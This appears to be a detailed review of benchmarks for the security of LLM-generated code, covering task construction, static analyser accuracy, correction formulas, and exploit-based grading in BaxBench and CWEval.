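Lian and colleagues, from Tencent and several universities, wanted tasks that resemble work on a real project. They started with more than 100,000 CVE records and kept about 50,000 that concerned web weaknesses, had a traceable fix, and came from popular or actively maintained projects. They then ran static analysers and kept the 199 cases where a finding coincided with lines that the fix had changed. After manual review they had 40 projects, and they made 80 altered copies of these through changes such as renaming variables and rearranging the code.

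If `download` had been part of a web application with its own CVE record, the task would start from the project as it was before the fix, with the vulnerable lines removed. The model would get the file with the gap, a description of what the missing code should do, the project's README, and related files, perhaps including the one that passes the visitor's file name to `download`. It would have to return a patch, which is a list of changes that a program can apply to the project automatically.

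The grader for each task is a static analysis rule written for that vulnerability. For `download`, the rule would follow the file name from the web request to the call to `open`. One project can set off several alerts, so a patch counts as secure if it reduces their number. A patch could therefore pass if it closed one route to the file system but left another open.

The missing code in A.S.E's tasks has a median length of 18 lines and ranges from two to 415. A.S.E covers only SQL injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser) and command injection (in which an attacker gets the server to run system commands). Half of its tasks are in PHP and only three are in Java. Because of how the team filtered the records, every task involves a flaw that a static analyser could find.

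### One target per task

Like Pearce and colleagues, Siddiq and Santos checked each program only for its target weakness when they tested two models on SecurityEval, and they noted that a program might contain others. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, a 2026 study by Firouzi and Ghafari, used human reviewers but also had them check only for the target weakness, so some samples the reviewers labelled secure may have other flaws.

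Yan and colleagues ran eight models on Python tasks from three benchmarks and used CodeQL to count samples with the target flaw and samples with any flaw. On SecurityEval, 24.0% of the programs from Llama 3.1 8B had the target flaw, but 40.5% had at least one flaw. On CyberSecEval, the figures for CodeLlama 34B were 17.8% and 36.4%. These models are old, but a newer one could show the same gap because it comes from the way the evaluator counts. The gap's true size is uncertain, since some of the additional findings may be false alarms and others may be the target flaw under a different CWE number.

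CyberSecEval's own scoring is stricter, because a sample fails if the detector flags anything in it. In A.S.E, each rule checks only for the original vulnerability, so the scoring is narrower.

Testing for a single weakness still makes sense because an evaluator can write a precise test for path traversal (CWE-22), but nobody can write one for every possible flaw. A paper overstates its result when it describes code that is free of CWE-22 as "secure".

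### A rate that assumes danger

Evaluators choose tasks that invite a flaw, so a benchmark's rate measures how often a model writes insecure code when the flaw is possible. Most programming tasks don't invite the flaw, so this rate can be far too high as an estimate for a typical function. It can also be far too low for a whole project, where a single mistake is enough to introduce the flaw. Suppose 5% of the functions in a project open files whose names come from untrusted users, and a model writes 40% of those functions insecurely. If no other function can have the flaw, only 2% of all functions have it. But if the project has 100 functions, five of them open such files, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is insecure is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

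Prompts also differ in how strongly they lead the model towards insecure code. One SecurityEval prompt, for a weakness in checking certificates, only asks the model to make a request to a website. The usual Python library checks certificates by default, so the model would have to turn that check off to write the insecure version. Another prompt asks for a function that runs whatever string it receives as a Python expression. Almost any function that does this is insecure, yet both tasks count equally towards the total.

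CyberSecEval and A.S.E also can't show whether models write safer code than people do. Their tasks come from places where the original programmer made a mistake, so the original code would fail every task. A model that fails half the tasks looks better than the programmers only because the benchmark leaves out the code the programmers got right.

### Asking for secure code

If a prompt asks for a download function without mentioning security, the resulting code shows what the model does by default. Adding "avoid path traversal" changes the test to whether the model can prevent a flaw that someone else has already identified. A model could easily do badly on the first test and well on the second.

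Yan and colleagues asked each model to list five vulnerabilities that the task might provoke, and then to write the code while avoiding them. This reduced the rate of target flaws by only 1.9% on average, although the reduction for GPT-4o was 12.4%. Hints worked better when they named the target weakness, explained how it could arise in that task and described how to avoid it. At least for the weaker models, part of the difficulty was evidently recognizing the weakness, and a prompt that names it removes that step.

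SecurityEval mixes the two kinds of prompt. Besides the task about validating a file name, it has one that reads "Get file name from request, validate the request, and delete the image file". Other prompts contain no such request, so the overall rate partly measures a model's default behaviour and partly measures how well it follows a vague request for safety.

Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less, though the evidence here comes from one prompt and one model. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rewrote a command injection prompt as a student's question and gave it to SafeCoder, a model trained to write secure code. Its secure rate fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they describe as minor sensitivity.

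### Tasks that a model may have seen

Documentation is a convenient source of tasks, but it is public, and language models are trained on public text. Tessa and colleagues warn that scores on benchmarks such as SecurityEval could partly reflect memorization. It is hard to predict whether this would make models look more or less safe. CodeQL's documentation shows bad and good versions of the same code, so a model might reproduce a memorized repair and look safer than it is. In an autocomplete task from CyberSecEval, a model that has memorized the original file might reproduce the flaw and look worse.

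Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge the risk and record which repository each affected task came from so that developers can keep those tasks out of training. This only helps if developers exclude them. The later benchmarks carry the same risk because LLMSecEval published secure solutions to all its prompts on GitHub, and the projects in A.S.E have public histories that include the fix.

The altered copies in A.S.E are meant to make memorized code less useful. Lian and colleagues found nearly the same results on the original projects and the copies, and they conclude that the benchmark is free from substantial leakage. This is some evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model that had learned the fix from the project's history could probably still apply it with the variables renamed. A more convincing test would compare a model's results on vulnerabilities from before and after its training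 data ends.

Benchmarks also reuse tasks from one another. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduces CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks in two parts, one of which adds secure solutions and tests to SecurityEval tasks. SecurityEval includes four of the tasks by Pearce and colleagues, and LLMSecEval is derived from the same set. Because these benchmarks overlap, good results on all of them are weaker evidence that a method makes code safer than the number of benchmarks suggests.

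### The mix of weaknesses

Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed papers published in 2025 at leading software engineering venues and found nine on the security or quality of generated code. At least eight tested Python, and six tested only Python. Five relied on one or both of two small sets of prompts, LLMSecEval and SecurityEval, and LLMSecEval's lead author was also the lead author of three of those five. The survey left out security conferences, where practices may differ.

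The survey also warns that comparing results across benchmarks can mislead, because their mixes of CWEs are very different. Papers often describe a benchmark by its number of CWEs and prompts, and *SALLM* (2023) uses these numbers, along with prompt style, to compare its dataset with SecurityEval and LLMSecEval. Neither number shows how the prompts are distributed among the CWEs. Yan and colleagues used 321 Python tasks from CyberSecEval, and 283 of them concern five weaknesses, of which command injection is the most common, with 83 tasks. In SeCodePLT, a larger Python benchmark, path traversal is the most common. Only three CWEs appear in all three of these benchmarks: CyberSecEval, SeCodePLT and SecurityEval.

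The mix of weaknesses in a benchmark can affect which model looks safer. Suppose two models have the rates of insecure code shown below. Benchmark 1 has 80 tasks on SQL injection and 20 on path traversal, and Benchmark 2 has the reverse.

| | SQL injection | Path traversal | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| Model B | 25% | 20% | 24% | 21% |

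Model A looks safer on Benchmark 1 and Model B looks safer on Benchmark 2, even though both benchmarks test the same models. With these rates, the ranking flips when SQL injection makes up about 57% of the tasks. If one model were better at avoiding both weaknesses, it would look safer with any mix of the two.

Real models avoid some weaknesses better than others. Datta and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder wrote secure code for 74% of SQL injection tasks and CodeLlama for 62%. For CWE-807, which covers security decisions based on untrusted input, CodeLlama scored 74% and DeepSeek-Coder 56%. A model's rank can also change between benchmarks. Of the models that Yan and colleagues tested, StarCoder2 had the lowest rate of target flaws on SeCodePLT (4.0%) and the highest on CyberSecEval (22.7%). The mix of weaknesses is probably not the only reason, because the two benchmarks also differ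 in the source and wording of their tasks.

Tessa and colleagues make a similar point about methods for improving security. An 80% secure rate in one paper can't be compared with 80% in another if the papers used different tasks and analysers. Giving every CWE equal weight doesn't solve this, since equal weights are another mix. In the example above, equal weights would put Model B ahead, by 22.5% to 25%.

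Publishing a separate rate for each weakness is more useful because readers can apply weights that suit their own software, but this requires enough tasks per weakness. In SecurityEval, 46 CWEs have only one prompt each. Collecting more answers to one of these prompts would give a better estimate for that prompt, but would provide little evidence of how the model handles the weakness in other tasks.

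## How often are static analysers right about generated code?

Even with good tasks, a score is useful only if the grader can tell secure answers from insecure ones, and in most studies the grader is a static analyser. Firouzi and Ghafari's *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* surveyed nine papers. Eight graded the code with tools such as CodeQL, Bandit and SonarQube, and four of those eight included no manual inspection. The few comparisons with human labels suggest that static analysers are not reliable enough to use alone, at least when nobody has adapted their rules to the tasks. CodeQL caught about a third of the insecure programs in one check and two out of 21 in another.

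### How an analyser reaches a verdict

An analyser checks source code against a set of rules. Each security rule describes one dangerous way of writing code and usually has a CWE number.

The simplest rules look for patterns in code. Bandit, a free tool for Python, turns a program into a syntax tree (a structured outline of its statements and function calls) and runs checks on it. Semgrep uses rules that resemble fragments of the code they search for. Both have rules for `eval`, a Python function that runs a string as code. Pattern rules are quick to run and easy to read, but Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that they match even when the task requires the flagged code. A rule that looks only for calls to `eval` flags them whether the string came from the programmer or from an unknown user.

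CodeQL can often make that distinction because it also tracks data. It stores the program in a database and searches for routes from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where such data is dangerous. Here is the unsafe download function as part of a website built with Flask, a Python web framework:

```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
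    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

A path traversal rule would trace the file name from `request.args` through `os.path.join` to `open`. The name passes through no safety check that the rule recognises, so the analyser reports a CWE-22 finding.

This only works if the rule's lists of sources, sinks and safety checks are right for the code. CodeQL's standard rule would probably not flag the original version, `download(name)`, because it contains no web request. That is sensible when a company scans a whole application, since the analyser also has the file that calls `download`. In a benchmark, the only evidence that a stranger chooses the name may be a sentence in the prompt, which the analyser doesn't receive.

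Static analysers can miss weaknesses when code is incomplete. According to Peng and colleagues, the detector used to choose CyberSecEval's tasks still flags only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples (29%), because the short snippets contain syntax errors and lack the code they depend on.

### What a CWE tag covers

A rule tagged with a CWE should flag only examples of that weakness, but it may not find all of them. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, warn that CodeQL's rules for a single CWE can be incomplete, and some CWEs have no rule.

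The web address rule that Peng and colleagues tested, which had two misses and one false alarm, shows how little of a CWE category a rule can cover. It is tagged CWE-20, improper input validation, one of the broadest entries in the catalogue, but it only looks for programs that check part of an address with Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. If an evaluator ran this rule and reported no CWE-20 findings, the result would exclude only one of the many mistakes that CWE-20 includes.

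*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two short C examples that CodeQL got wrong. The first program asks for memory with `malloc` and uses the result at once. If no memory is available, `malloc` returns a null pointer and the program may crash, but CodeQL's rule missed this. The second program writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimal places, into a buffer with room for 100 characters. CodeQL warned of an overflow, although the number needs at most five characters, including the one that ends the string.

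Another miss is more debatable. Dai and colleagues show a function that runs a backup script whose name the caller supplies. CodeQL's rules for command injection (CWE-78) didn't flag it. Dai and colleagues count this as an error because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script provided, which any correct answer has to do in some form, so CodeQL's verdict is at least defensible. Some of the misses in these studies are probably disagreements about what counts as a flaw.

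### 1,080 programs checked by hand

The most detailed check is by Firouzi and Ghafari. They used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for tasks from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval under a prompting method that made it criticise and revise its own drafts. One reviewer examined every program, and a second independently examined 108 of them. Their labels matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

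The reviewers found 39% of the programs insecure. Semgrep flagged 40% and CodeQL 20%. Semgrep's total looks excellent, but it flagged many of the wrong programs:

| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Both flag it | Either flags it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 34% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% | 76% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 32% | 6% | 37% |

Firouzi and Ghafari report the recall and precision in the first three columns, and the remaining figures are calculated from those. For CodeQL, about 421 of the 1,080 programs (39%) were insecure, and it caught 34% of them, or 143. Its precision was 67%, so it must have flagged about 214 programs in total, including 71 secure ones. There were 659 secure programs, so the false-positive rate was 71 out of 659, or 11%.

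The same arithmetic implies that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on about 68% of the programs and Semgrep on about 63%. The paper's text gives 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, and the two sets of figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Agreement is low in either case, since a grader that called every program secure would have agreed with the reviewers on 61%.

Researchers sometimes try to improve an analyser's results by reading its warnings and discarding the false alarms. This doesn't find the insecure programs the analyser missed, and it can make the estimated share of insecure programs less accurate. Without its 71 false alarms, CodeQL would have reported 143 insecure programs out of 1,080, or 13%, which is further from the true 39% than the original 20%. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) describes such an audit,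 in which 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's were correct. That is respectable precision, but an audit that starts from warnings can't measure recall.

Both tools missed the flaw in a program that checks whether a redirect leads to example.com. The check accepts `https://example.com@evil.com`, but browsers treat `example.com` as a user name and go to evil.com. Firouzi and Ghafari found that GPT-4o often proposed this code as secure.

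That example also suggests caution about the 34%. GPT-4o had already revised these programs to remove the problems it found, so the remaining flaws may have been unusually subtle. CodeQL might catch a larger share in first drafts or in code from weaker models. The reviewers also looked only for each task's target weakness, so a correct warning about a different flaw could count as a false alarm.

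### Three analysers, three answers

Dai and colleagues compared the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with functional tests. CodeQL classed 99% of GPT-4o's programs as secure, compared with 75% for Bandit and 64% for Bearer. The gap was similar for the other models.

Bearer could also be flagging secure code, so CodeQL's misses may not explain the whole gap. In one set of results, Bearer flagged about 395 programs and reported the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327) 200 times. An outdated hash function is dangerous for storing passwords but usually harmless for finding duplicate files, and a pattern rule may well flag both uses.

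The analysers can also disagree about whether a security method works. PromSec repeatedly rewrites a prompt until Bandit finds no problems in the resulting code. On a second set of tasks, Bearer's results suggested that PromSec made the code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral less secure, while Bandit's suggested the opposite. PromSec's use of Bandit to guide its rewrites may have affected this comparison.

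To find out which graders were right, Dai and colleagues examined a random sample of programs that Mistral wrote after security training. They also included two language models as graders. The text gives the sample size as 44, but each row of the results adds up to 42 (21 insecure and 21 secure).

| Grader | Insecure programs caught | Secure programs flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
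| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 23 of 42 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 22 of 42 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 24 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 42 |

No grader did much better than chance. The analysers missed most of the flaws, while the language models flagged almost everything. Qwen reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its logs, although the program had no logging. It wrongly flagged 86% of the secure programs, and Llama flagged all of them. Dai and colleagues give the models' false-positive rate as nearly 50% because they divide by all samples, not just the secure ones. Qwen and Llama are both older models, so these rows don't show how well a current model would judge code.

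The sample is also small. CodeQL caught two of the 21 insecure programs, which is consistent with a true recall of about 1% to 30%, so its true recall here may be only slightly lower than in the larger study.

Results from other checks vary widely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that in SecurityEval's test of GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the target weakness in 18% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Even if all of CodeQL's findings were correct, its recall was at most 25%. CyberSecEval's detector did better, with a recall of 79% against manual labels.

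Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, got lower figures for a detector they call ICD, apparently the same one. They used 400 insecure and 400 secure programs from CyberNative, a dataset that pairs a secure and an insecure answer to each question. The detector caught 70% of the insecure programs and wrongly flagged 48% of the secure ones. CodeQL flagged 150 of the insecure programs and 148 of the secure ones, so its warnings were practically useless for telling the two apart here. The labels came with the dataset, and an answer labelled secure might still contain another flaw, so the true false-positive rates could be lower.

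### Deleting the dangerous line

If a model leaves out the part of a program that could be insecure, a static analyser has nothing to flag, so the program counts as secure.

Dai and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that creates files with random numbers in them. Its first program worked but contained path traversal vulnerabilities in three places. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that favours secure code as the model chooses each token. The new program consisted of import statements and the first line of a function, so it was secure but could not create the files.

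This was a common outcome. On BigCodeBench, about 146 of DeepSeek-Coder's original programs worked but had security warnings. Dai and colleagues tried four methods for making generated code safer, and counted how many of these programs lost their warnings but stopped working. They then checked by hand how often the cause was missing code:

| Method | How it works | Unflagged but broken | Share with code removed |
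|---|---|---:|---:|
| SVEN | Trains the model on secure and insecure code | 69 | 75% |
| PromSec | Rewrites the prompt using Bandit's results | 63 | 92% |
| CodeGuard+ | Controls the choice of each piece of text | 31 | 68% |
| SafeCoder | Trains the model on secure and insecure code | 20 | 60% |

Some of the other programs were junk, such as the word "task" over and over.

A security score that ignores function can therefore improve while the code becomes less useful. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs counted as secure rose from 75% to 85% according to Bandit, and from 64% to 73% according to Bearer. But the share that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed those tests with no warning from any of the three analysers, which is the share a programmer could use, fell from 32% to 24%.

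Earlier evaluations of these methods mostly missed the problem because they measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, often HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model can learn to avoid file operations and system commands and still do well on HumanEval, which rarely requires them. Running functional tests on the same programs that the analyser grades would reveal this.

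### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator who knows an analyser's error rates can use the earlier formula for the reported rate to estimate *p*, the true share of insecure code. With CodeQL's recall of 34% and false-positive rate of 11% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the formula becomes

flagged rate = 0.34 × *p* + 0.11 × (1 − *p*) = 0.11 + 0.23 × *p*.

With these error rates, CodeQL would flag 11% of the programs if none were insecure and 34% if all of them were, so every result falls within a narrow range. If 40% of the programs are insecure, CodeQL flags about 20% of all programs, and if a better model lowers the insecure share to 30%, it flags about 18%. A reader could easily dismiss this two-point drop as noise, although the new model produces a quarter fewer insecure programs.

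Solving the equation for the true share gives

*p* = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

For a flagged rate of 20%, the formula gives (0.20 − 0.11) / (0.34 − 0.11), or about 39%. This matches the reviewers' figure because the error rates came from the same programs.

The correction also magnifies random error, because dividing by 0.23 makes every error in the flagged rate more than four times as large. If an evaluator runs CodeQL on 1,000 independent samples and it flags 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. After the correction, the margin is about 11 points, so the true rate could be from 28% to 50%. This range assumes that the evaluator knows the recall and false-positive rate exactly.

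Measuring an analyser's error rates requires hand-labelled code. To estimate a recall of 34% to within ten points, an evaluator needs about 86 insecure programs, which means labelling about 220 programs if 39% are insecure. But if those 220 programs are chosen at random and labelled reliably, they give the insecure share directly, to within about six points. In this case, the estimate from the labels alone is more precise than the corrected score from 1,000 programs.

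### When the correction fails

The formula is useless if recall and the false-positive rate are nearly equal. In the study by Xu and colleagues, they were 37.5% and 37% for CodeQL. At those rates, CodeQL would be expected to flag between 37% and 37.5% of a set, whatever the true share of insecure code. If it happened to flag 40% of a new set, the formula would give a true share of 600%.

The correction also fails if the error rates come from different code. CodeQL flagged about 1% of GPT-4o's programs on BigCodeBench. Correcting that figure with the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's study gives a true share of about −43%, which is impossible. Both studies used GPT-4o and CodeQL, but the tasks and prompting were different.

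Lunghi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that error rates don't carry over. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs from three benchmarks and compared the warnings with a separate security check for each benchmark. They used security tests for SecEvalPlus (a 140-task subset of CodeSecEval), working attacks for BaxBench (a set of web server tasks), and a language-model judge for RiskyPy. The table includes only programs that worked correctly, and its false-positive rates are calculated from other figures in the paper.

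| Benchmark | Model | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 2% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 36% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 31% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 86% |

For the same model, recall ranges from 4% to 94%. It is high on RiskyPy partly because RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a trial solution. The analysers also flagged 86% of the secure programs there, so a warning does little to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones.

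The two BaxBench rows matter most for comparing models. DeepSeek's and Qwen's true rates of insecure programs differ by 20 percentage points, but their flagged rates differ by only three. For DeepSeek, the analysers flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. With those error rates, the formula would give a lower estimate of insecurity when the flagged rate is higher.

Some researchers argue that an analyser can compare models well enough even if its absolute rates are wrong. This is true if the error rates are the same for every model and recall is higher than the false-positive rate. The ranking is then correct on average, although the gaps between models look smaller than they are. But a model that tends to write its flaws in forms that the rules miss will look safer than it is. Error rates can also differ between weaknesses. Suppose an analyser catches 70% of SQL injections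 and 10% of path traversals. A method that repairs 100 SQL injections removes about 70 correct warnings, and one that repairs 100 path traversals removes about ten, so the first looks seven times as effective.

Recall and the false-positive rate are also only as good as the human labels behind them. People agree fairly well when they look for one named weakness. Besides the kappa of 0.94 above, two coders in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) agreed on 18 of the 20 samples they used to check each other's work. When Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts the broader question of whether each of 50 programs was secure, the experts agreed on only 33. One called 30 secure and the other 17. The same analyser would have different error rates depending on which expert's labels the evaluator used.

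### When one analyser both guides and grades

Analysers can also help models write code. A typical system runs an analyser on the model's draft, gives the model any warnings and prompts it for a new version. If the same analyser then grades the result, the grade measures whether the model removed the warnings, which it can do without making the program secure.

Lunghi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. In Steering, one of their methods, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The table shows the results on RiskyPy's 73 tasks, before and after Steering. The first column of results counts programs that work and that neither Semgrep nor Bandit flags. The second counts programs that work and that the separate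 judge rates secure.

| Model | Works, no warnings | Works, judged secure |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

Steering greatly improves the code of all three models according to the analysers, but the judge, a language model, finds an improvement in only one, and a much smaller one. The paper tests four such methods on each model. The analysers show a statistically significant improvement in all 12 comparisons, but the judge's verdicts confirm only two. The judge makes mistakes too, but it agreed with each of the two experts more often than they agreed with each other.

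Part of the difference comes from false alarms. Before Steering, more than half of DeepSeek's programs worked and were secure according to the judge, but the analysers passed only 10%. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from rewriting code that was already secure. In other cases, the model removed the flagged pattern but left the program insecure.

Acting on a false alarm can also break a program. BaxBench requires each web server to accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment it runs in. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore advice that conflicted with the task. Nobody could then reach the server, so attacks on it also failed. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 34% to 4%, while the share that worked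 fell from 66% to 48%.

An independent grader would help, but a second analyser isn't necessarily independent. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, and on RiskyPy their flagged rates rose and fell together.

### What analysers are still good for

The best argument for analysers is that they can grade far more code than people can. Sun and colleagues tested ways of editing a model's internal parameters to make its code safer. They collected 25 answers to each of 53 security prompts at each of three randomness settings and repeated this ten times, producing almost 40,000 programs for each combination of model and method. At two minutes per program, one reviewer would need more than 1,300 hours to grade a single combination.

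An analyser's results should also be repeatable if its version and rules stay the same, and other researchers can find and correct its mistakes. The study by Sun and colleagues uses a benchmark whose creators inspected its rules by hand and found one false alarm and one miss. They reported both to CodeQL's developers, who fixed them.

Rules written for specific tasks seem to make static analysers much more accurate. Sun and colleagues ran CodeQL with 29 standard rules and 12 task-specific ones. They then inspected 40 programs by hand, about half of which CodeQL had flagged, and agreed with it on 37. Precision was 95% and recall 90.5%, far better than in the studies above.

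The recall figure is probably too high, though, because the sample contains roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged programs. In the full results, unflagged programs are usually more common, which means more missed weaknesses. About 10% of the unflagged programs in the sample were insecure. If CodeQL flags 30% of all programs and the sample's error rates hold, it correctly flags 28.5% of all programs, and about 7% are insecure but unflagged, which makes recall about 80%. That is still impressive, although the 10% comes from only two misses.

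Using several analysers has limited benefit. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, 76% of the programs that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged were insecure. Their figures imply that about 37% of those flagged by only one tool were insecure, which is roughly the rate for the whole set, so a warning from only one tool was almost uninformative. Of the programs that neither tool flagged, about 30% were insecure. Warnings from both tools are therefore decent evidence of a flaw, but a program with no warnings can't be assumed to be secure.

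A reasonable compromise for a large study is to write or adapt a rule for each task, run functional tests on the same programs, and have people label a random sample from each model. That sample has to include programs the analyser passed, because only those can show what it missed.

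## Do executed attacks or language-model judges grade better?

A successful attack is better evidence than a language-model judge's verdict, because the tester can see the damage, such as the program returning a secret file. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is secure. Judges can look for flaws that nobody wrote a test for, but they often flag secure code as vulnerable. Because attacks mostly err by missing flaws and general-purpose judges by raising false alarms, a grader that combines them can be better than either alone.

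### Two tests for one function

The functional and security tests for `download` could look like this, where `base` is the path of the download folder:

```python
import secrets

def works(download, base):
    (base / "report.txt").write_text("hello")
    return download("report.txt") == b"hello"

def resists(download, base):
    secret = secrets.token_hex(16)
    target = base.parent / "secret.txt"
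    target.write_text(secret)
    for name in ["../secret.txt", str(target)]:
        try:
            if secret.encode() in download(name):
                return False
        except Exception:
            pass
    return True
```

The secret is random, so the function can't return it by luck. An exception counts as resistance because refusing the request is a correct response. Neither test checks how the programmer wrote the function, so any safe method can pass, even one that no static rule would match.

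Peng and colleagues use both functional and security tests in CWEval, and the security tests check more than return values. For denial of service, they set a time limit. For memory errors in C, they compile the program with an address sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access while the program runs. For SQL injection, they check whether the data is still intact. They also use insecure reference solutions to confirm that code can pass the functional tests without being secure.

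Passing such a test still doesn't make a function safe. Suppose a model writes this check:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
if not path.startswith(BASE):
    raise PermissionError("outside the download folder")
```

The function stops both attacks in `resists`. But if the server also has a folder called `/srv/app/files-backup`, a visitor can ask for `../files-backup/users.db`. The resulting path begins with `/srv/app/files`, so the function opens the file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, argues that a passed exploit test is a property of the code, unlike a static label, which is a property of the checker. That is true of a successful attack, but a passed test also depends on which attacks the tester thought of.

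### Computing func@k and func-sec@k

CWEval reports two scores. The first, func@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples passes the functional tests, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one passes both the functional and the security tests. If a model writes n samples for a task and c of them pass both, then for that task

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn at random from the n all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For func@k, c is the number of samples that pass the functional tests.

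Suppose a model writes five samples for each of two tasks. On the `download` task, four samples work, and two of those are also secure. On the database query task, all five work but none is secure.

| | func@1 | func-sec@1 | func@2 | func-sec@2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `download` | 80% | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Database query | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 20% | 100% | 35% |

The 70% comes from 1 − C(3, 2) / C(5, 2), or 1 − 3/10.

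The samples are the same in every column, but the security score rises from 20% to 35% when k goes from one to two. A user benefits from the second sample only if they can tell which one is secure. CWEval is meant to simulate users who can't, so k = 1 is the relevant figure for them. The choice of k can change the score a lot. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 50% at k = 1 and 71% at k = 50.

Dividing func-sec@1 by func@1 gives the share of working code that resists the attacks, here 20/90, or 22%. Without func@1, a reader can't tell whether a model's code is insecure or just doesn't work.

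The combined score also shows when security training breaks code. On CWEval, SafeCoder's training cut CodeLlama 7B's func-sec@10 from 40.7% to 18.3%, because many more of the model's programs didn't work.

### Attacking a whole web application

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ask models to write a complete web backend, the part of a website that runs on the server. The 392 tasks combine 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, with 14 web frameworks in six languages. The functional tests and most of the attacks reach the server only through web requests, so the same attack can be run whichever framework the model used.

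Other attacks inspect what the application leaves behind. One type takes the stored passwords from the database and tries to recover them with a dictionary of common passwords. The attacks on each application cover an average of 3.3 of the benchmark's 13 CWEs, so a model can't pass by avoiding just one target flaw.

Security experts listed attacks they suspected would work, then extended the list after studying solutions by people and by GPT-4o, partly with Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser. They then compared the attacks with Snyk Code on 237 working programs from OpenAI's o1 model. Snyk Code missed 64 programs that the attacks had broken. It flagged 25 programs that the attacks had not broken, but the experts agreed with only seven of those warnings. The attacks may have missed more than these seven, because Snyk Code can reveal only the flaws it recognises and had already helped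 shape the attacks.

In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder check. They had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 applications and ran the old and new attacks on the same solutions. The new attacks marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure. Of the 2,227 solutions that worked, the new attacks missed only 164 insecure ones that the old attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check for unencrypted passwords. The new attacks included more variants of an attack in 11 applications and covered more CWEs in six. For a file search service, the experts had tested only path traversal, while the new attacks also included command injection.

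The team audited all 71 new attacks by hand and found one unsound, so most of the extra findings are probably real rather than false alarms.

Vero and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on security, since code that survives may have other flaws. The comparison suggests that the bound was quite loose. Spurious attacks can also make the scores too low. Von Arx and colleagues found that attacks for resource exhaustion (CWE-400) were often spurious in both sets, because the tasks never specified how much traffic or data the server had to handle. They left CWE-400 out of their main results.

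### Testing the tests

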